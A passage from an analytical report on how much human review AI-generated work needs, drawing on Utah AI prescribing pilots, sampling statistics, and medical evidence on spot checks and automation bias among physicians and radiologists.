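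Utah has set different numbers for other drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers an AI that renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review renewals for 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% of all renewals each month. The draft's review plan lists agreement with physicians as a measure but gives no pass mark. For Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, the department requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Higher pass marks and more reviews make sense for drugs that can do more harm than an acne cream.

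Progress through the stages can be slow. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described the pilot as still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorizing every request.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted that pilot suspended immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted it, and argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Agreement rates are a weak answer to this objection, because a physician who reviews the answers the AI collected may agree that a renewal is safe when a physician who examined the patient might have changed the drug. Agreement on 1,250 patients can't rule out that kind of error if the review can't detect it.

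As physicians check less, more depends on who is liable for mistakes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for the acne pilot, says the state does not endorse the technology, and it bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output. Once the app prescribes directly, a patient has the company's promise to answer for errors, but no physician has approved her prescription before she uses it.

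### Why a model update resets the count

The rule of three treats each check as a draw from the same process, but an updated AI is a different process with its own error rate. If the old version made no errors in 500 checked cases, its error rate was probably below 0.6%, but that result puts no limit on the new version's rate. The new version may well be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. Developers now release new models several times a year, so the model could easily be replaced during a 12-month pilot.

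New instructions, a longer list of drugs or a different group of patients can also raise the error rate, even if the model stays the same. So a signer who wants to rely on a track record needs to know exactly which system produced it, but an outside supplier may not tell her when something changes.

She doesn't always have to start again with new cases. If she has kept the old inputs, she can run them through the new version and compare the results. If it gives the same answer in 480 of 500 cases that a physician has already approved, the physician has to review only the 20 that differ. This works only if the old cases still resemble the current ones and the developer didn't use them to tune the update. It also works much better when the AI chooses from a short list of creams than when it writes a legal brief, because every new draft of a brief has different wording that somebody has to read.

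### Deciding which answers may go out unreviewed

So far, the signer has used a sample to decide whether to trust all of an AI's output. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use one to decide which answers may go out unreviewed. In their set-up, one AI writes an answer and a second scores it. If the score is too low, the first AI revises the answer, up to a set number of rounds. Answers that reach the required score go out without a human check, and a human expert handles the remaining tasks.

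The organization has to choose a combination of score and number of rounds. Before it starts, experts judge a sample of the answers that each combination would release. For each one, the method calculates how likely the experts would have been to find so few errors if the true error rate were at the organization's limit. When they find none, this is the same calculation as the clean-sample formula. The method applies a stricter test than usual because, with 30 combinations to try, one might look safe by luck. Of the combinations that pass, it picks the one that releases the most answers. If none passes, experts do everything.

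Cho and Sun tested this on about 8,500 questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit on errors and 90% confidence. The first drafts were right 54% of the time, and ten rounds of revision raised this to 89%, still too low to release every answer. A simpler rule, releasing an answer after several high scores in a row, released 77–87% of the answers but broke the 5% limit. Requiring several perfect scores in a row stayed within the limit but released at most 1.3% of the answers.

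The method kept errors among the released answers at about 1.2%. With 1,000 expert judgments, it released an average of 2.5% of answers, because it approved nothing in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it released 24%. On a harder set of questions, 800 judgments were not enough to approve any combination at the 5% limit.

These numbers are far above the 59 clean checks that rule out a 5% rate, partly because the answers contained some errors and partly because the experts' judgments were spread over three possible scores. No more than about one in eight judgments concerned the strict score that usually won. Cho and Sun prove that the number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so approving an AI that is only slightly better than the limit takes a very large number of judgments. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a gap of five percentage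 points took 600 judgments and a gap of one point took 16,300.

The guarantee also assumes experts who make no mistakes. If they caught only 60% of errors, a 5% limit would actually be about 8%. In the financial test, the "expert" was mostly an answer key, which Cho and Sun corrected with an AI's help. For work without an answer key, each judgment would take an expert's time, and whether the method saved time overall would depend on how long checking a task takes relative to doing it. Suppose the organization can't use the 5,000 answers that its experts judge, and then saves an expert from doing 24% of later tasks by hand. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27, it recovers the time after about 5,600 more tasks. At the lawyer's 0.95, it needs nearly 20,000, all with the same version of both AIs.

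## What happened where professions replaced full checks with spot checks?

Medical researchers have tested several ways of checking less, mostly on work done by people. The results are unusually informative because researchers could often find out later what a lighter check had missed.

### A second look at one smear in ten

In a cervical smear test, a laboratory screener searches a slide of cells for cancer or changes that could lead to it. The most dangerous mistake is to call an abnormal slide negative. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, therefore require the laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the cases its screeners called negative before it reports the results. The laboratory picks these cases at random but must include some from women at higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor confirms every abnormal result, so only the negatives are spot-checked.

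Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat that limit as a target. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, or just under five minutes each. Conventional smears normally take longer, at six or seven minutes each, according to Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008) in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*. Newer liquid-based slides are quicker to examine. In August 2026, New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposed a limit of 80 smears, or six minutes each.

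A random 10% review can find only about a tenth of the missed cases, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. In *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001) estimated how often reviewers do make mistakes, using a trial with 25,124 slides. Manual rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides it covered, so a 10% review would find about 27% of that tenth, or about 3% of all missed cases. In the trial, the 10% review found 11 cases and lowered the laboratory's miss rate by less than 1%. Rescreening with AutoPap, an automated slide scanner, found 80 cases.

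*Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of check on the same 6,135 smears from public clinics in Brazil.

| Check | Missed cases found | Time, relative to the random review |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examining a random 10% of negatives | 7 | 1 |
| Re-examining negatives chosen by the patient's clinical risk | 32 | 2 |
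| A rapid look at every slide before the normal screening | 132 | 2 |

Rechecking smears chosen by clinical risk found about twice as many errors per hour as rechecking smears chosen at random, and the rapid look found about nine times as many. Normal screening alone caught 71.3% of the abnormal smears, and adding the rapid look raised this to 92.2%. *Efficiency of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, 2007), a dissertation on the same smears, reports that the random review found no high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer. The random review also caught only 54% of the abnormal smears in its own sample, which fits seven out of thirteen.

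A rapid review of a Pap smear takes only a minute or so and misses more on each slide than a full examination does. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Schenck, 2000) pooled the published studies to compare rapid review of all negative slides with full re-examination of a random 10%. Rapid review found 4.7 times as many extra abnormal slides, and 7.9 times as many with high-grade lesions. Since it covered ten times as many slides, it must have caught a little under half of the abnormal slides that a full examination of the same slides would have caught, but nearly four-fifths of those with high-grade lesions. The abnormalities it missed were mostly milder ones.

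Rapid review also raises many false alarms. In the pooled studies, only about 9% of the slides that looked suspicious were abnormal, and somebody had to examine the others properly to clear them. Its advantage over fully re-examining a random sample also varies. Utagawa's team gave 3,067 negative slides a rapid review and found 77 abnormal ones, five of them high-grade. Full re-examination of 370 slides found 22, four of them high-grade. These numbers are too small to outweigh the pooled result, but they show that a random sample can sometimes do better than that result suggests.

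British laboratories chose quick rechecks. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening program, describes the recommendation to recheck every negative or inadequate slide for 60 seconds instead of re-examining 10% of them at normal speed.

### Using the sample to measure the screeners

Rechecking a random 10% could still be worthwhile as a way to measure how good the screeners are. US laboratories also use it this way, since each screener's workload limit depends partly on the results of rechecking her sampled negatives. Utagawa and colleagues think the review is useful for supervising inexperienced staff, but ask why only 10% of women should receive this level of care.

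The measurement is accurate only if the reviewer catches the errors, though. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) states that most US laboratories that rely on rescreening report catching well over 95% of abnormal smears. Large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. Gill (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee, cites a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 tests and reported no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. It is much more likely that the reviewers missed errors than that half the screeners made none.

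Doing the rapid look first largely solves this problem. A second person then screens every slide in full without knowing the first result, and we can count how many of the abnormal slides she finds were missed by the rapid look. Suppose she finds 100 abnormal slides, and the rapid look caught 60 of those plus six that she missed. If the rapid look catches about 60% of all abnormal slides, she probably missed about ten in total. This estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same difficult slides, but it is much better than assuming that the reviewer catches everything.

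A laboratory at McGill University in Montreal used this method on 51,792 smears. Renshaw and colleagues estimate that the laboratory's full screening caught 85% to 88% of abnormal smears overall, but individual screeners' rates ranged from 64% to 100%. The same method would work for any AI output that two people can judge independently.

### Comparing trial data with medical records

In a clinical trial, hospitals enter each patient's results into a database. The trial's sponsor traditionally sent monitors to compare every entry with the patient's medical record, a slow process called source data verification. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a full check of 486 patients in an ovarian cancer trial, which took an average of 1.2 days per patient. The monitors raised 6.7 queries per patient. A later quality check of 25 of these patients covered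 about 2,400 entries each. If those patients were typical, the monitors queried roughly three entries in every thousand.

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) is the largest analysis of these checks. It covered 1,168 trials by 53 sponsors, according to *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, which summarizes studies of the method. Sheetz and colleagues counted the errors that source checks had found and concluded that the checks have "limited value as a primary quality management process". They also thought that site visits could help find unreported medical events at some hospitals.

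The study came from TransCelerate, a drug industry group that had developed its own method of risk-based monitoring. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014) quotes one of the researchers, from the trial software company Medidata, calling full verification the "old school way". The finding may well be right, but the companies involved stood to save money by checking less.

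A randomized comparison called ADAMON gives stronger evidence. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues assigned 213 hospitals and clinics in 11 academic trials to full or reduced monitoring. Full monitoring meant checking every patient's data against the source. With reduced monitoring, monitors still confirmed that patients existed and had consented, but they checked other key data for as few as 20% of patients, or 50% at sites with noticeable problems. The researchers left out the riskiest trials, where the two plans would have been almost the same.

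Independent auditors who did not know which plan a site had followed then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major problem for 64.2% of patients at fully monitored sites and 59.2% at the other sites. After adjusting for differences between trials and between sites, the researchers found practically no difference. Full monitoring could have lowered the share of patients with major problems by at most 8.2 percentage points, and it took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

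The reduced checks did catch fewer errors. Monitors reported problems for 61.6% of patients under full monitoring and 33.3% under the reduced plan, because they looked at fewer patients. But knowing about more problems did little to reduce them. Many came from overcomplicated trial rules, such as when to change a dose, and a monitor can't go back and give a patient the right dose. Finding an error is worth much more when the signer can still correct the work.

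The sample did measure quality well. Monitors found problems for 62.0% of the patients they checked under the full plan and 64.1% of those they checked under the reduced one. A sponsor could therefore have learned from the sample alone that a trial was going badly.

Full monitoring did seem to catch more unreported serious adverse events, such as an unexpected hospital stay. Of the serious adverse events that sites didn't report on time, 18% stayed unreported under full monitoring and 31% under the reduced plan. Monitors find these omissions by comparing medical records with the database, so when they check only a sample of patients, they miss omissions for the rest. The comparison is a raw count of 73 unreported events, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it agrees with the exception that Sheetz and colleagues made.

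Regulators have since accepted sampling. The current guideline on running trials, E6(R3), comes from ICH, the body that harmonizes drug standards between countries. It took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and the US regulator released it as final guidance that September (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*). When deciding how much to monitor, sponsors must consider how likely a hazard is, how detectable it would be and how much harm it would do. These factors correspond closely to p, s and L.

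Under the guideline, monitors may check a sample of the data against the source, and may need to change the sample size if earlier results were poor. They must still verify that the most critical data match the source. Sponsors can also look for suspicious patterns across the whole database, such as blood pressure readings that hardly vary.

*Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of the method, points out that people wrongly took "all data were verified against the source" to mean that the data were correct. Even a complete check can leave errors, because the people doing the comparison make mistakes and the medical record can be wrong.

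### Re-reading a sample of scans

Radiology departments use samples mainly to measure and teach. In RADPEER, a program of the American College of Radiology, a second physician re-reads a random percentage of scans after the original report. According to the summary in *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, the two readings typically differ in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the differences don't matter clinically. Re-reading 5% of just five kinds of scan would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year.

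These rates could be too low, because the second physician can see the original report and may work for the person who wrote it. Other programs have found higher rates. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* cites a comparison with major differences in 5.8% of cases and minor ones in 21.1%, though programs define these terms differently. It also cites a study of 3,779 examinations in which errors were more common than average in abdominal CT scans and less common in ultrasound. A department could use that pattern to re-read more of the scans that are hardest to interpret.

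A disagreement between two radiologists doesn't show which of them was right. The real test is what happened to the patient, but *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* explains that tracing that outcome for every kind of scan would take too much time and staff. Departments therefore use agreement between radiologists instead, so a review counts as a success even if both overlook the same tumor.

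### Letting an AI decide which mammograms need two readers

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reading is a check on the first and takes roughly as long. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid most second readings.

The trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening. Lund University explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, or 45% less reading. The measured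 reduction in the interim analysis was 44%.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening. Each percentage is out of the cancers found by screening plus "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists did not find more cancers simply by raising more false alarms. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

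The rise in detection looks less impressive next to the small fall in interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been detected within two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. For a signer, the trial's best-supported conclusion is that radiologists did much less reading without missing noticeably more cancers.

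In the trial, the AI examined every mammogram and, for most women, in effect replaced the second radiologist, so the trial did not test one radiologist working alone. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing which mammograms a second radiologist read and how much came from the AI's marks on the images. In other experiments, wrong AI suggestions have misled radiologists, so marks from a worse system could do harm.

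### Ranking the risk and learning what got through

A signer who checks selectively needs to know where errors are likely. The mammography score predicted this well enough to pick out the 10% of examinations that most needed a second radiologist. The clinical history of women in the Brazilian study was a cruder guide, but still better than chance.

Risk labels in clinical trials have a worse record. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies that used ADAMON's risk scheme, and monitors did not find more problems in the high-risk ones. The researchers suggest that high-risk studies are better prepared because regulators watch them more closely. A trial of a dangerous drug also counts as high-risk partly because a mistake could do great harm. That raises L but not p, the chance of a mistake, so a signer who wants to find the most errors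 per hour needs to rank work by p.

Nobody can tell whether a ranking works without another way to find the errors it missed. Breast screening can use interval cancers for this, and ADAMON used auditors. When a US laboratory finds a high-grade lesion or cancer in a smear, it must review the woman's negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. It must also compare serious smear results with any biopsy. These reviews come too late to prevent some of the harm, but they let a laboratory discover that its checks are too light.

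Mistakes also have to be rare for a light check to be safe. In the standard Swedish group, fewer than two women per 1,000 had an interval cancer after two radiologists read their scans. If an AI leaves a serious error in 10% of its briefs, as in the invented example, a lawyer who checks only the tenth she ranks as riskiest will sign many flawed briefs unless her ranking is almost perfect.

### Where the comparison with open-ended AI work fails

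The medical evidence applies best to AI work made up of many similar items, each with a definite right answer. A lawyer with an hour to check thirty citations could do the equivalent of a rapid look at a smear by looking up all thirty, or could read three of the cases in full. Looking up all thirty is better for catching invented cases but catches little else, whereas a rapid look at a smear can find the same lesions as a slow one, just less reliably.

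Open-ended work is harder to check with a second look. A checker can find a missed abnormal cell by looking at the slide again, but has to search outside a legal brief to find a precedent it omits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes a similar distinction between finding something in an image and working out a diagnosis and treatment plan from unstructured information. The strongest evidence that AI helps comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, which are both tasks of the first kind.

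A risk score for briefs would also be hard to build. Developers of a mammography AI can train and test it on old scans, knowing which women later turned out to have cancer. Lawyers have no comparable archive showing which old briefs left out their best argument. An AI can rate its confidence in each brief, but without known outcomes the lawyer can't tell whether the briefs with low ratings are worse.

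Missing arguments are also rarely discovered later, because a client who loses may never learn that a better brief would have won the case, and one who wins has no reason to ask. The firm could pay another lawyer to research a random sample of its cases from scratch, much as ADAMON paid auditors. This would take twenty hours a brief, too slow to protect most clients, but it could show how often the AI leaves out something important.

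Even then, the result might arrive too late to be useful. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. If a law firm took that long to test a general-purpose AI, its lawyers would have stopped using the model years before the results came out.

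## How many errors do people catch when they do check?

The value of a partial check depends on s, the chance that it catches an error when there is one. In the invented example of the ten-hour job, s was 60% for a two-hour check and 90% for a full one. Evidence from smear laboratories casts doubt on such figures, since manual rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides it covered. Those reviewers were checking other people's work. A person who checks AI work starts from a finished answer that is usually right, and psychologists have studied how this affects people since the early 1990s, first with automation in aircraft.

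### Watching a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The participants had to catch any faults the system missed. They overlooked many more of these when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They did well when watching the engine was their only task, so they overlooked faults mainly because their attention went to the tasks that seemed to need it. A lawyer with other work to do has the same reason to give less attention to a tool that rarely fails.

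Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later gave people in a flight simulator an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored the flight better. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologists' explanation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. Someone who signs an AI-drafted brief can make both mistakes if they accept a misquoted case and don't look for the precedent that the AI left out.

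In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias and complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them.

Rare errors are also harder to notice, even without automation, because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

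If signers behave the same way, s falls as AI improves. Suppose a better model cuts the share of faulty work from 10% to 1%, and the miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, as in the luggage task. The share of signed work with an error then falls from 1.6% to 0.3%, which is about a fivefold drop instead of the tenfold drop there would be if the miss rate stayed the same.

### Four faulty replies to patients

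A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues comes close to what a signer of AI text does. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 practicing primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained a serious error:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
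- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, which puts s at about one third. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, 15 missed the one about the child, and only one corrected all four.

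Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and roughly another quarter edited it but left the error in. Of all the physicians who made edits, only a little over half fixed the error, even though this group includes everyone who made a change because they had noticed it. A record of edits is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the substance.

The result is worrying partly because the drafts were short enough for a physician to read in about a minute. Anyone who suspected a misspelled drug name could look it up. Physicians missed the misspelling, which was visible in the text, about as often as they missed the emergencies, which they had to recognize from the patient's message. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

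The estimate is rough because it rests on four errors, and a different four could have given a very different average. Also, no physicians wrote their replies from scratch, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the blood clot without an AI draft.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

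When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 19.8% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. The most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate these mammograms correctly, but still got more than half of them wrong.

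The AI may have been less harmful than these figures make it look. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so the 80% is probably higher than it would have been without AI, but the experiment included no such readings for comparison. A wrong rating also isn't necessarily a missed cancer, since it may be only one step off on the scale.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent study, from July 2026, that did measure radiologists without AI. In the study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, ten readers examined mammograms unaided, and six weeks later used a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% without AI but only 39% with it.

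False alarms did not have this effect. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they worked unaided. A mark gives the reader a spot to examine and dismiss, whereas nothing prompts a second look at an unmarked cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the unmarked cancers slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The drop is so small that many readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it.

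The unmarked cancers are the half of this experiment more relevant to the lawyer with the AI-written brief, because a brief that looks complete may lead her to stop searching for a precedent she would have found on her own.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found that wrong AI estimates hardly affected senior radiology residents. Twenty junior and senior residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates differed from the sound versions by 33 to 80 percentage points. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For senior residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

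These seniors were still in training, yet they did much better than the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment. The most likely reason is that the errors they faced were easier to catch. Knowing the subject protects a checker when she has the evidence she needs, and here the report described the findings in words, so a resident who knew what they meant could see that a low risk estimate didn't fit. The seniors rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the juniors.

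### Physicians trained to question AI

Physicians trained in AI can still accept its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

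The physicians given sound recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those given the flawed set did so in 76.1%. The second figure seems to include the three cases in which the flawed set's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given the flawed set got about 62% right on the three with errors.

That is much better than the radiologists did with wrong suggestions, but consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The others worked from the case itself, which a signer reviewing a finished draft can't do without setting the draft aside. The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, so it shows that the course did not prevent the problem but not whether it helped.

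The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of the effect that researchers attribute to automation may therefore be ordinary deference to a plausible second opinion, to which a law partner signing an associate's brief is also susceptible.

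Physicians can also make the same mistake as an AI without copying it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

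Most of the matching errors would thus have happened anyway, because the cases were difficult. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Counting only how often people agree with a wrong AI would attribute all of these errors to the AI. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The benefit in ordinary practice may be smaller, because the comparison group had no reference tools and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

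### Why harder checks invite more deference

Automation bias increases with the difficulty of verifying an answer independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education. This is probably the most important finding in the research for people who sign off on AI work when a full check takes nearly as long as doing the job.

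The calculation behind the Hand formula is part of the explanation. A person who believes errors are rare has little reason to spend an hour confirming one answer, though she might spend a minute. When the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment was told that few briefs contained errors, it mostly looked up nothing. Apparent bias can therefore be a sensible decision based on a wrong estimate of p. But physicians also missed errors in drafts that took a minute to read, so the effort of checking can't be the whole explanation.

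The kind of check also matters. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, traces of the heart's electrical activity, that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, so they caught about three-quarters of the errors. A clinician who can read the trace can check the machine's answer against it directly. The comparison with other experiments is loose because the people and the errors also differed, but it fits the results for the senior radiology residents.

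A written diagnosis gives the checker much less to test. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that checking one takes "much the same reasoning as reaching a conclusion independently", which would put the signer's checking cost ratio close to 1. The review offers this hypothesis to explain a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

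The physicians would have done better if they had copied GPT-4's answers. The trial did not measure why they didn't. Poor prompts may have been partly to blame, but physicians may also have rejected correct answers because they disagreed with them. A checker who can't tell good answers from bad ones will approve some faulty work and redo some sound work, so checking is less reliable and takes more work than the break-even formula assumes.

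Anyone who reviews a finished AI draft is also at a disadvantage because they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its answer first.

### Consultations in which nobody seemed to copy

The best evidence against widespread copying is a randomized trial at two hospitals in western China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. In two of the three groups, patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report. Their consultations took 3.1 minutes when the patient had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes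 when the patient had not used it.

If the specialists had been copying the reports, their own notes should have differed from the notes they wrote for patients without a report. A statistical classifier did little better than guessing at telling the two groups of notes apart. The researchers also found no significant differences in how the specialists recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

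This is reassuring about real clinics, where physicians see the patients and can ask their own questions. But the trial tested for copying, and nobody planted errors to see whether the specialists would catch them. When a chatbot is usually right, physicians who copy it will mostly write the same thing as physicians who think independently. The reports disagreed with the specialists' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the type of entry, though many notes had blanks that ruled out a comparison. If specialists had accepted a few wrong suggestions among hundreds of good ones, the classifier would probably have missed it.

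The specialists' job also differed from a signer's because they examined each patient themselves. In effect, they did the work by hand with a summary beside them. The trial suggests that people can keep their own judgment when they still do the work, but it gives little reason to think that people who only review the result can do the same.

### What laboratory conditions do to the numbers

Experiments need high error rates, because otherwise a few dozen participants would see too few errors to measure how many they catch. In the physicians' study, 22% of the draft replies were faulty. The radiologists' supposed AI was wrong 30% of the time after its first ten suggestions, and the residents' estimates were wrong about half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that the 2023 mammography results can't be applied directly to practice because systems in clinical use make far fewer errors.

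That objection is decisive for the total number of missed errors, p(1 − s). In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians sent an uncorrected serious error in about 15% of all their replies. If only 2% of the drafts had contained such an error and the physicians had still caught a third of them, the figure would have been about 1.3%.

The high error rate is much less of an objection to the estimates of s, the share of errors people catch when they check. People have good reason to stay alert when one draft in five contains an error, and the luggage searches suggest that they would miss a larger share if errors were rare. Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians had already become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, s would be lower in practice than in the laboratory.

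Other differences could have the opposite effect. No patient could be harmed by a fictitious reply, so some physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. But the participants also knew that researchers would examine their answers, and they didn't have a full waiting room, which could have made them more careful. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those an AI makes on its own. Nobody has measured the net effect. The electrocardiogram study does suggest that clinicians can catch most errors in practice, at least when the check is easy.

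### A usable range for s

The experiments measured slightly different things, but each gives the share of cases that people got right although the AI was wrong.

| Task | Right when the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Editing replies to patients | About 33% | None |
| Rating mammograms, least experienced | 20% | 80% with correct advice |
| Rating mammograms, most experienced | 46% | 82% with correct advice |
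| Finding cancers that the AI missed | 39% | 71% without AI |
| Choosing the next step, junior residents | 45% | 77% with correct advice |
| Choosing the next step, senior residents | 89% | 91% with correct advice |
| Diagnosing written cases, AI optional | About 62% (inferred) | 90% with correct advice |
| Correcting heart-rhythm readings | About 75% | None |

A reasonable starting estimate is that a professional who reads through AI text and relies on her own judgment catches a third of the errors, with a plausible range of about 20% to 60%. A catch rate of 75% to 90% is realistic only for a competent checker who has the evidence in front of her and can quickly test the answer against it. All of these experiments involved medicine, so applying the results to lawyers or engineers takes some guesswork.

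The range applies when a lawyer judges the brief's reasoning on an unsettled point, but not when she looks up citations, because her trust in the AI can't change what a database contains.

If a checker catches only a third of errors, she needs to check 179 items without finding an error, instead of 59, to rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence.

A low s also changes the best way to do the ten-hour job. Suppose the two-hour check catches a third of the errors instead of 60%, and the nine-hour check catches 60% instead of 90%. With 100 hours at stake, the two-hour check is still best. But the nine-hour check is no longer best at any stakes, and with more than about 170 hours at stake, the signer's best option is to do the job by hand.

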